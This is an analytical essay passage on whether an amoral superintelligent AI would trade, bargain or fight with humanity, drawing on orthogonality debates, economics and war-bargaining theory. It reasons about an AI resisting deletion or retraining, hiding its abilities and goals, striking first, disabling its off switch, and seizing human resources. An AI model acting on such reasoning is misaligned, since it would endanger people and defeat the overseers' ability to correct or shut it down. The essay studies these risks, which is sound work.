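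Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. This is true of cars, but a superintelligence, unlike a car, might think about whether a journey is worth making.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon base their objection on that difference. They argue that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. But the claim that AI would escape human control requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

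Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, greatly improved Go program. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the program can work out that robbing a bank or killing people would help it win, but it never thinks that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why a program that can reason about robbery and killing could not also have that thought.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider the thought that something is more important than winning, and reject it. If "important" means important to the program's goal, then nothing is more important than winning. An intelligent agent can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes it less likely to believe it is.

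Like Omohundro, Häggström expects an AI to keep its present goal, because it would judge any new goal by the old one. But he suggests that a paperclip maximiser might switch to protecting ecosystems if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it and offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return for the switch. A psychopathic AI could likewise decide to become less selfish, but only if that served its present interests.

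This reply is convincing for an agent with one clear and fixed final goal. People rarely have such a goal, which Häggström regards as a kind of confusion, and an AI trained on human writing may not have one either. If its goals were vague or conflicting, reflection could change them, as Müller and Cannon expect, but the change might not be for the better. An AI that began with a vague concern for people might conclude on reflection that it had no reason to keep that concern.

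Häggström also leaves open whether there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's goals. If there are, the Go program might be mistaken when it concludes that human deaths do not matter.

### Knowing what is right without caring

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), considers a superintelligence that knows objective moral truths, if they exist. It might still not care about them. Moral internalism would rule this out, because it holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

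Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not make anyone safer, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will conclude that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but it will still have killed everyone. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override these judgements.

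One could object that an AI unable to make sincere moral judgements would lack an important kind of understanding, and so would not be superintelligent. Bostrom answers that an agent might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths fully and still be excellent at planning. Whether to call such an agent intelligent is then mostly a question about words. To predict what it will do, we need to know what it can achieve and what it wants.

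Russell replies to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in the same way. Brooks thinks that any program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals would understand the problems it was causing people. Russell agrees that it may well understand them, but says they would be none of its concern.

None of this shows that an intelligent AI is likely to be amoral. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers who defend the thesis as a claim about what is possible, then use it as though it showed that hostile AI is probable. Dung thinks critics would have to show that some abilities cannot be learned without particular goals. He doubts this because developers can train the same kind of system to pursue almost any reward. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game properly. But he leaves open whether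 training on such varied rewards could also produce the ability to handle many complex real-world tasks.

### What psychopaths show

The philosopher Peter Railton, whose suggestion Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may have a common root. If so, removing one ability might damage the other. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence, though philosophers were already debating what these deficits show.

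In a 2002 paper, Shaun Nichols used psychopaths to challenge moral rationalism, the view that anyone who reasons well enough will be motivated to act morally. Psychopaths often reason well about other matters, so he thought a defect of reason was unlikely to explain their behaviour. He considered their weak emotional response to other people's suffering a better explanation. If he is right, an intelligent agent without that response could know what people call wrong and have no motive to avoid it.

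It is less clear that psychopaths understand morality as other people do. Most people think that if the rules allowed it, talking in class would be fine but hitting someone would still be wrong. In a small study in 1995, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic offenders largely failed to make this distinction. They tended to describe both kinds of act as wrong even if the rules allowed them, possibly to make a good impression. In 2012, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl reduced that incentive by telling offenders in advance how many of the acts most people considered wrong even without a rule against them. Offenders' overall psychopathy scores then did not predict how well they picked out those acts, although scores on some parts of the checklist did.

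In a 2005 reply to the argument from psychopaths, Heidi Maibom argued that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, because they overlook information outside their immediate focus and persist with plans that have stopped working. They are also often poor at looking after their own interests. On this view, psychopaths are not fully rational, so they do not show that a fully rational agent could be amoral.

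In 1987, Newman, Patterson and Kosson gave prisoners a card game in which the chance of winning was 90% for the first ten cards and fell by ten percentage points with each further ten, until it reached zero. A player who stopped after 50 cards would have 20 more wins than losses, while one who played all 100 would have ten more losses than wins. Psychopathic prisoners tended to keep playing too long. When the researchers showed players their results so far and made them wait five seconds before the next card, the psychopathic prisoners stopped about as soon as the others.

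This supports Maibom's claim that psychopaths are often imprudent, but it is weak evidence that amorality and imprudence have to go together. A five-second pause improved the prisoners' gambling, and there is no reason to think it also made them more moral. In human brains, the two defects may share a cause that a machine lacks, such as a weak response to fear or punishment. Prison samples may also miss the psychopaths who look after themselves well.

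The argument defines the psychopathic AI as good at reasoning about means, so it would stop once it was likely to lose. This skill would make the AI more dangerous than most human psychopaths when it had a good chance of winning, but also easier to influence through its interests, because it would notice when a threat was credible or an offer was better than what it could take.

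## Would it gain more by trading with humans than by taking?

A psychopathic AI might gain from trading with people even if it did everything better than they did. It would then have a selfish reason to keep them alive and working. But it could gain no more from trade than their work is worth to it, and the land and energy they use might be worth far more. Trade reliably protects people only if something also keeps the AI from taking what they own.

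### Why a better worker still gains from trade

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall wrote in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* (2007) that an AI without a conscience would be "a superhuman psychopath", and he expected someone to build one. But he thought AIs would have good reasons to deal honestly with people. One was comparative advantage, the ability to make something while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarise Waser's *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008) as arguing that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals.

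Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 units of A or 1,000 of B, while a human can make one unit of A or two of B. For each unit of B it makes, the AI gives up one unit of A, while the human gives up only half a unit. The human therefore has the comparative advantage in B, even though the AI makes it 500 times as fast.

Both sides gain at any price between half a unit and one unit of A per unit of B. At three quarters of a unit, the human spends an hour making two units of B and sells them for 1.5 units of A, whereas an hour spent making A would have produced only one unit. The AI saves 1.8 seconds, because it needs 5.4 seconds to make the 1.5 units of A and would have needed 7.2 seconds to make the two units of B itself.

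That saving is so small that if the AI had to spend two seconds explaining the job or checking the work, it would do better to make B itself. If it became ten times faster at making both goods, it would save only 0.18 seconds. But if it became ten times faster at making A alone, it would give up ten units of A for each unit of B it made, and the human could ask for up to 20 units of A for an hour's work. How much human labour is worth to an AI therefore depends on how unevenly the AI's abilities improve.

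The economist Robin Hanson made a case for trade that does not require people to have useful skills. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law To Values*, he argued that sharing a legal system with robots matters more than giving them human values. If robots can get what they want only through voluntary trade, people need not care much what the robots want. Hanson compared life among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have little work to offer, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property.

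### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading. It assumes that each side keeps what it owns, so it does not cover an AI that could take what humans own.

Suppose a human's output is worth two units a day to the AI, but the AI could get 50 units a day from the land and energy that support the human. Even if the human worked for nothing, the AI would be 48 units a day better off using those resources itself. If seizing them used up 10,000 units, the AI would recover that amount in about seven months. This is why the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model trades only while it gains more by trading than by using force.

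*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human trades a video for two hamburgers, the AI saves 10 joules. But if the AI took the human's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

Hall thought taking would yield less than this, because a conqueror could easily destroy most of a rich country's wealth. He cited World Bank figures that put wealth in rich countries at about $439,000 per person, of which only 2% was natural resources and 17% was produced capital, such as factories and roads. The rest was intangible, mostly people's skills and the value of their institutions. This is a strong argument against conquest by a human army, but a weaker one against conquest by an AI with better skills of its own, which might want only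 the land and factories.

Secure property would change the outcome of the example. A human who owned land worth 50 units a day to the AI could rent most of it out and live well without working, like one of Hanson's retirees. So people could prosper even if their labour were not valuable, provided the AI had to pay for what it used.

### Horses and the price of food

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960. A horse could still pull a plough in 1960, but tractors had made its work worth less than its keep. Feeding horses and mules had also taken more than a fifth of American cropland, which farmers could now use for something else. The horses owned none of that land, so they had nothing else to live on.

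Charles Dillon argues in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) estimates about a one in three chance that wages will fall too low to keep a person alive within 20 years, and about a two in three chance within 100. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as technology that could replace human workers in every task.

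His argument starts from the standard view that a competitive market pays workers what one more worker would add to output. With made-up exponents, his model of the economy looks like this:

*Y* = *A* × *L*⁰·⁶ × *K*⁰·³ × *W*⁰·¹,

where *Y* is output, *A* the level of technology, *L* labour, *K* capital and *W* land. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, they fall by only 37%, and a 58% improvement in technology would make up for that. Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years. But he expects innovation to run into physical limits eventually, while land and energy stay scarce. Hunger normally sets a floor under wages, because the supply of labour shrinks when workers starve. AIs that could do the same work would lower that floor to the cost of running them.

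The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *What about the horses* that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital, which raise the value of their work. He adds that an extra human can free AIs to specialise in what they do best. One reader objected that AIs are not in limited supply, so the money spent keeping a human alive could instead run a new AI that did the job better.

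The economist Noah Smith answered that objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that computing power will always be limited, so an AI should spend it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people. His argument holds as long as feeding people does not use up whatever the AI is short of. *Learning more from horse employment history* uses a simple model to suggest that timing matters too, because people can stay in work above subsistence only if technology that assists them improves quickly enough compared with technology that replaces them. If assistive technology improves at 2% a year and replacement technology at 10%, the ratio of the second to the first will grow almost tenfold in 30 years.

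Barnett does not predict that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. In a world with a psychopathic AI, people could rely on these only if the AI could not cancel them.

### Salib and Goldstein's proposal

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs rights to make trade possible. Under present law, the company that made an AI owns both the AI and everything it earns, and may delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore expects to be replaced and has a reason to act first.

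They represent this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or keeping it under total control. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

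If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

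A right not to be deleted can make the AI obey, but only if there is enough value to share. In one version of the game, humans still make the AI work for them, but the law requires them to treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, while humans get 3,500. The AI then obeys. But if a one-sided attack does more damage, so that the winner gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to split. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Such a right is also hard to believe in, because whatever the AI gains from it comes at humans' expense.

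Salib and Goldstein instead recommend letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. Trade creates value, so both sides can gain. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time. Without enforceable contracts, whichever side delivered first would risk getting nothing back, so neither would go first. The AI also needs property rights so that its owner cannot confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue so that people cannot force it into a deal by threatening to destroy it.

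No court could enforce a contract not to wipe out the other side, since the winner would control any remaining courts. But courts can enforce small contracts, and the two sides can make them repeatedly. If each trade is worth three units to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. In the earlier condition for a takeover, trade raises *D*, the value of the peaceful alternative, and property raises *L*, because an AI that owns something has more to lose if an attack fails.

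The proposal suits a psychopathic AI unusually well because it requires only that the AI respond to incentives. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in each case had roughly similar abilities, and neither could replace the other's workers with copies of its own, as an AI might.

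### When trade is worth less than the spoils

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value an agent gives to later gains, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if the AI discounts heavily enough, no number of trades would make trading better than attacking. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day would prefer to attack if it saw more than about a 20% chance each year that trade would end, for example because people shut it down. More frequent trades at the same profit per trade would make it more willing to keep trading.

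A larger problem is that the model treats the spoils of an attack as a one-time gain and trade as a continuing one, although captured land and power stations would also keep producing. If they yield 50 units a day and trade yields two, trade falls further behind every day. Salib and Goldstein could reply that 5,000 already stands for everything the spoils will ever produce. But then, for the argument to work, trade with humans has to be worth more than everything humans own, and someone who doubts that human labour will stay valuable would dispute that.

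They accept that the value of human labour depends on what the AI is short of. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is short of chips. It hires people to maintain its servers and pays them in vaccine formulas, so that it can spend its computing power on primes. If it were short of energy instead, people would be using up what it needed, and it would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They think a very capable AI might end that shortage by inventing fusion reactors. It might also end a shortage of chips by building more factories, and then it would no longer need people to maintain its servers.

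Peace is not guaranteed even when trade is worth more than the spoils. If each side expects the other to attack, both should attack. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to the AI. It will cooperate only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 5,100, that estimate must be below about 9%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights early, while AIs are still too weak to demand them, as a sacrifice that shows people mean to cooperate.

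Early rights could also help an AI become strong enough to stop cooperating. It could save its earnings, then buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, and would require them to report how they use their computing power. They argue that without rights a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway, so in the worst case the rights only delay the conflict. But the delay could do great harm if it turned a fight people might have won into one they would certainly lose.

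Nobody can impose fines or bans on an AI that no longer needs human courts to enforce its contracts and no longer fears the police. Salib and Goldstein agree that their scheme fails for an AI this strong, but they describe such an AI as one that faces almost no risk from a conflict, or no meaningful limits on what it can do. By their own standard, the test is whether an attack is worth more than continued trade. An AI that had to give up 10,000 units to gain 48 a day would be far from invulnerable, but it could still decide to attack.

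### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

Hanson's proposal may work better with many AIs than with one. If AIs own property and follow the same laws with one another as with people, an AI that robs humans weakens rules that protect its own wealth. Hendrycks argues that AIs which discard the weak show one another what to expect. This point about reputation applies to property as well as to lives.

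Suppose ten AIs each own property worth 200 units and could divide 100 units of human property equally. Each would gain ten. If the seizure raised an AI's risk of losing everything by more than five percentage points, it would lose more than it gained. If each AI owned 2,000 units, an extra risk of more than half a percentage point would be enough to deter it. If the AIs' wealth grew while humans' did not, the AIs would have less and less reason to endanger the property system to take what humans owned. The weaker AIs would face the most danger, since the stronger ones might seize their property next.

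This works only if AIs believe that robbing humans makes them less safe from one another. They could instead agree on a rule that protects only AIs, since AIs and humans are easy to tell apart. In the nineteenth century, American courts protected settlers' title to land that the government had taken from Native Americans, and the settlers' property rights survived. Hall expected AIs to keep far more detailed records of one another's conduct than people can, and to form groups of reliable partners. If they could also prove to one another how they would behave, as he thought possible, an AI might cheat humans without losing other AIs' trust.

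The argument also depends on AIs having separate interests. Salib and Goldstein think the first AGI might be the only one that matters, because it could discourage investment in others. They also think its copies would act as a single agent if they shared goals and could coordinate. Such copies would have no reason to fear one another, so they wouldn't need a law that also protected people.

An AI would find it harder to seize only human property if other AIs had a stake in it. An AI that had lent money to people, or owned companies jointly with them, would lose money if another AI seized those people's assets. Salib and Goldstein give an example from early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition imprisoned wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. Foreign merchants could not recover what they had lent to the prisoners, so they became reluctant to do business with any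 Portuguese. The king and the nobility could do little against the Catholic Church's policies in such a religious country, and the Inquisition used what it seized to find more victims.

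## Would the two sides fight or strike a deal?

If fighting would harm both sides and both have a realistic idea of who would win, an AI and humanity can each do better by dividing what they want than by fighting over it. This is true even of a psychopathic AI, because a deal doesn't require goodwill. But they may fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win, or if one side can't make a promise the other can believe. Both problems could be unusually severe between humans and AIs. A deal could also leave humans with very little, since what each side can demand depends on its strength.

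### The room for a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when they could agree on a settlement beforehand and avoid the losses of war. In his example, two people can share $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each person, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

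In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies this model to AI. Let the disputed resources total 1, let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a war, and let *d* be the share of the resources that the war would destroy. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI, so it will accept any share at least that large. War is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans, so they will let the AI have up to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The gap between these limits is *d*, so there is more room for a deal when a war would destroy more.

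| AI's estimate of *p* | Humans' estimate of *p* | *d* | Least the AI will accept | Least humans will accept | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.48 | None |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

If the odds are even and a war would destroy a fifth of everything, a deal would give the AI between 40 and 60%. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, a deal is still possible, but humans would keep only about 1 to 2%. The model therefore gives more reason to expect a deal than to expect that humans would do well from it.

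In the earlier condition for a takeover, *D* is the value of the AI's best peaceful alternative. Bargaining lets humans raise *D* by offering more. Anyone defending the premise NO BETTER OPTION must therefore explain why humans would not, or could not, make an offer that the AI preferred to war.

Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the two sides can divide what they disagree about. He thinks the second assumption rarely fails, because states can pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Computing power, energy and money are even easier to divide than land.

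According to Clifton in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, spite reduces the room for a deal because a spiteful agent sees the other side's losses as partly making up for its own. If an AI wants only to make humans worse off, no deal is possible. A psychopathic AI is indifferent to humans rather than spiteful. Indifference doesn't reduce the room for a deal, so the AI has the same reason as anyone else to avoid a war that would cause it heavy losses.

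Conflicting goals are not enough to predict a war. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, expect AIs and humans to compete for scarce resources and for control of the AIs. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that states also have conflicting long-term goals, and that anyone who predicts destruction should describe a concrete mechanism for it. Goldstein's paper on war offers information failures, power shifts and missing focal points as candidates.

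### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, humans put the AI's chance at 40%, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. The AI demands at least 64% of the resources and humans demand at least 48%. These demands add up to 112%, so there is no deal. With this level of destruction, bargaining fails whenever the AI's estimate of its own chances is more than 25 percentage points above the humans' estimate.

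Goldstein gives many reasons why such a war would be hard to predict. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its probability of winning. The fighting might be over computer networks rather than territory, and biological weapons would not affect an AI. Nobody has fought a war like this, and engineers have little insight into how an AI would pursue its goals.

But difficulty alone does not cause disagreement, as Goldstein acknowledges, because both sides might be equally unsure and settle on similar odds. Disagreement can even make a deal easier. If each side overestimates its opponent, as in the last row of the table, there is more room for a deal than if both had been right. War requires the two sides' combined confidence in winning to be too high.

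Goldstein expects humans to be overconfident, because many people will assume that AIs can only be obedient tools. Humans certain of victory would leave the AI at most 0.2 in this example. The AI would then prefer war if it put its chance of winning above one in four.

The two sides could in principle compare what they know, but Fearon argues that each has a reason to bluff or keep secrets. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but the Russians would not have believed its claims about the strength of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

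An AI could be in the same position. If its best weapon were an undiscovered flaw in the software that runs power stations, revealing the flaw to prove that it could win would let engineers fix it. Revealing its abilities would also give people a reason to restrict it. It might therefore conceal its strength, and people would offer it too little.

Fearon, however, knew of no clear case in which leaders saw an opponent refuse to back down and concluded that it must be militarily stronger than they had thought. Errors of reasoning may therefore cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do. Goldstein says that war could happen even if both sides acted rationally, but one of his main reasons for expecting disagreement is human complacency, which looks more like a failure of rationality.

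### A deal that the AI will outgrow

Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, a deal can fail because those odds are about to change. Suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 1. A war in the first round settles both rounds and destroys 10% of the resources in each. The AI's chance of winning is 0.1 in the first round and will be 0.95 in the second.

If humans attack now, they get 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 on average. If they wait, the most they can get is everything in the first round and 0.145 in the second, because by then the AI will accept no less than 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. That adds up to 1.145, so humans attack.

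The war is bad for the AI too, since its expected payoff is only 0.18. If the AI could bind itself to take just 0.3 in the second round, humans would get 1.7 and both sides would be better off. But once the AI was strong, nothing would make it keep that promise. This is a commitment problem, and the AI's selfishness doesn't solve it, even though a selfish AI would want to be able to commit.

Fearon stresses that the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it expects no later attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

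The example therefore differs from the argument about a psychopathic AI. Humans start the war, and they win it nine times out of ten. If they choose peace instead, they probably end up with a small share of the resources and little power to object, so peace is more likely than war to disempower them.

Goldstein points out that an AI might strike first if it foresaw a human attack. Totschnig's *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would deliberately try to eliminate humans because it saw them as a threat to its existence. An AI with a 10% chance of winning, however, would do better to hide how fast it was improving than to attack. Its secrecy would make people's estimates of the odds less accurate, so the fear of a power shift could also lead the two sides to disagree about those odds.

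Goldstein expects large shifts because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve themselves. The size of the shift matters because, in the example, humans could do at least as well by waiting if the AI's chance of winning rose to no more than about 42%. Powell (2006), another political scientist, likewise argues that several kinds of commitment problem all involve large, rapid shifts in power.

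### When the deal itself changes the balance

Some concessions strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939, Stalin wanted a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the advantage to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that Fearon thinks both clearly wished to avoid.

Goldstein thinks an AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, so it couldn't rely on whatever it received in return. Humans would face the same problem if they let an AI improve itself in exchange for a promise of good behaviour.

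Fearon's analysis suggests that such disputes lead to war only if even the smallest concession would change the balance sharply. Two sides can hand over land a little at a time and adjust as they go. They could do the same with computing power, but an off switch either works or does not. A compromise might have to limit the switch to some data centres.

A first-strike advantage creates another commitment problem. Suppose the AI would win 70% of the time if it struck first but only 30% if humans did, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each side could expect to get 56% of the original resources by attacking first. No division of the resources gives both sides that much, so neither can trust the other to keep the peace, even though they agree on all the facts.

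Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that this alone has often caused wars, since the European powers had lived in peace for years before 1914 with the same weapons. Surprise may matter more between humans and an AI. People could delete an AI before it had copied itself anywhere, and an AI could disable its off switch before anyone noticed.

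### Limits on a war

Goldstein's third cause, missing focal points, concerns how far a war goes once it has started. He models the choice as a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best if they cooperate, but each is safer not cooperating if it doubts the other will. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
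|---|---|---|
| AI fights a total war | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0 |
| AI fights a limited war | 0 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

Each side does best to copy what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people coordinate in such situations using focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. Armies have stopped at rivers and coastlines, and have refrained from using gas or nuclear weapons, because each side expected the other to recognise the same line. Goldstein argues that these lines work best when they apply to both sides. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own that people could offer to spare if it spared theirs. Its data centres may also be inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing those who live nearby.

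Fearon finds this kind of game an implausible cause of war, because two parties who both want the better outcome could talk to each other. This objection is strong if the payoffs are right, but the asymmetry Goldstein describes may change them. If an AI with no cities to lose could get 0.5 instead of 0.3 by fighting a total war against people who held back, it would choose total war whatever they did. Talking would not help, because the AI would have no interest in limits. A psychopathic AI is especially likely to be in this position, since the deaths of civilians would matter to it only if people could retaliate.

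### An attack that the AI might lose

Uncertainty about victory deters an AI only if it has something to lose. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources. It can expect to get 24% of the original resources by fighting, so it keeps the peace if it already has more than that. The desperate AI described earlier, which expected people to delete it, would fight at much worse odds. Goldstein, quoted in The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?*, says conflict becomes rational for AIs when they control enough resources that their chance of success outweighs the advantage humans have in designing them to be shut down.

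Even a powerful AI might doubt that it would win. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that an apparent opportunity to take over could be a test, and that monitors could be watching. An AI that will eventually be strong enough to win easily will be less sure of winning earlier in training, and people could try to make a deal with it then.

Doubt has much more effect on an AI with satiable preferences, such as the one described earlier that would keep the peace for a tiny share at even odds. It could also disagree sharply with humans about the odds without causing a war. If it thought it had an 80% chance of winning and humans thought it had a 40% chance, it would demand a share of only about 0.4%, and humans would let it have up to 52%.

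A deal would be difficult because people cannot see what an AI wants, and an AI that would settle for little has a reason to say it needs a lot. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying AIs to reveal any goals their developers did not intend, and letting them spend the money as they like. Their purchases would be evidence of what they want, although a patient AI could hide its goals by buying something harmless and waiting.

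People could also buy cooperation one task at a time. Suppose a safety task would lower an AI's chance of taking over the universe from 50% to 49%. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would require almost 2% of the universe in return, while the $394 AI from the earlier example would require $1.99. Nobody could credibly promise such a large share of the universe.

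### Promises that the other side can believe

Humans have trouble making credible promises to an AI. Its developers control most of the information it sees, and testers may regularly make it offers they don't intend to honour. The AI may also suspect that whoever is in charge years later will not pay. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends keeping some communication channels free of fake offers, setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs, and putting evidence of past payments into public records that are hard to forge.

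These measures would work better for a single company than for humanity. In the bargaining model, each side is a single decision-maker, but no one can make a deal on behalf of all humans. If one laboratory promised not to delete an AI, a government could still order the deletion, or a rival laboratory could build a replacement that made the AI worthless. Goldstein adds that politicians might start a war against AIs to distract voters from unemployment.

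AIs might be better than people at making binding promises. Clifton suggests that an AI could let another agent inspect copies of it until that agent was satisfied about its intentions. Two AIs could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. In the two-round example, a psychopathic AI would have purely selfish reasons to make such a commitment, because by binding itself to take 0.3 it would avoid a war that would probably destroy it.

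Most of this work concerns bargaining between AIs. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), for instance, considers commitments that advanced AIs might make to each other but humans cannot make. An AI that could read another AI's code might trust what it found, but people can't yet inspect a large model well enough to be sure it will keep a promise. They might have to rely on other AIs to inspect it, and would then need a reason to trust those AIs.

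Clifton gives several reasons why even AIs might fail to use these methods. They might be able to start a destructive war before they can build successors that others could verify. Making themselves more transparent might take time that a rival could use to get ahead. Some AIs might also be so complex that others could learn how willing they were to fight only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

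The ability to make firm commitments can also cause a war. Suppose both sides would prefer any split that gives the AI 40 to 60% of the resources to fighting. If the AI irrevocably commits to taking at least 58% and humans to keeping at least 55%, they will fight, although either demand alone would have allowed a deal. Clifton suggests that each side could also commit in advance to a fallback procedure in case their demands clash. But being better able to commit also makes threats more credible, so he thinks a partial improvement could lead to more conflict overall.

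### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research on how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI. He would also design AIs to analyse evidence as humans do, so that the two sides reached similar estimates of the odds. But accurate estimates don't always favour peace. If humans learned that they had a 90% chance of winning now and a 5% chance later, as in the two-round example, they would have a reason to attack.

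He would prevent large power shifts by limiting how fast AI abilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. This remedy addresses the problem most directly, since in the example keeping the AI's later chance of winning below about 42% is enough to solve it. It is also hard to carry out, because each company or country would gain by exceeding the limit while the others kept to it.

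Goldstein proposes creating focal points by clearly separating civilian from military AIs, or by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that a war might stay within its borders. He also borrows an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955, a public list of the retaliation that each act of war would bring. The list might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers that people would destroy in return. This would give an AI something to lose, but only if people could still reach those computers after an attack. A territory of its own could also make an AI stronger, which raises the same problem as the islands in the Gulf of Finland.

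He also proposes that AIs become citizens of existing democracies or form a democratic state of their own, because democracies have almost never fought one another. He suggests trade, which would give both sides more to lose from war, and designing AIs in many different ways, which might make it harder for them to unite against humans. The evidence about democracies comes from human voters, who suffer from war themselves and mostly care about other people to some extent. An elected government of psychopathic AIs would represent citizens who gave no weight to human lives, so it would keep the peace only while they expected to lose more from war than they would gain.

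### The limit of the model

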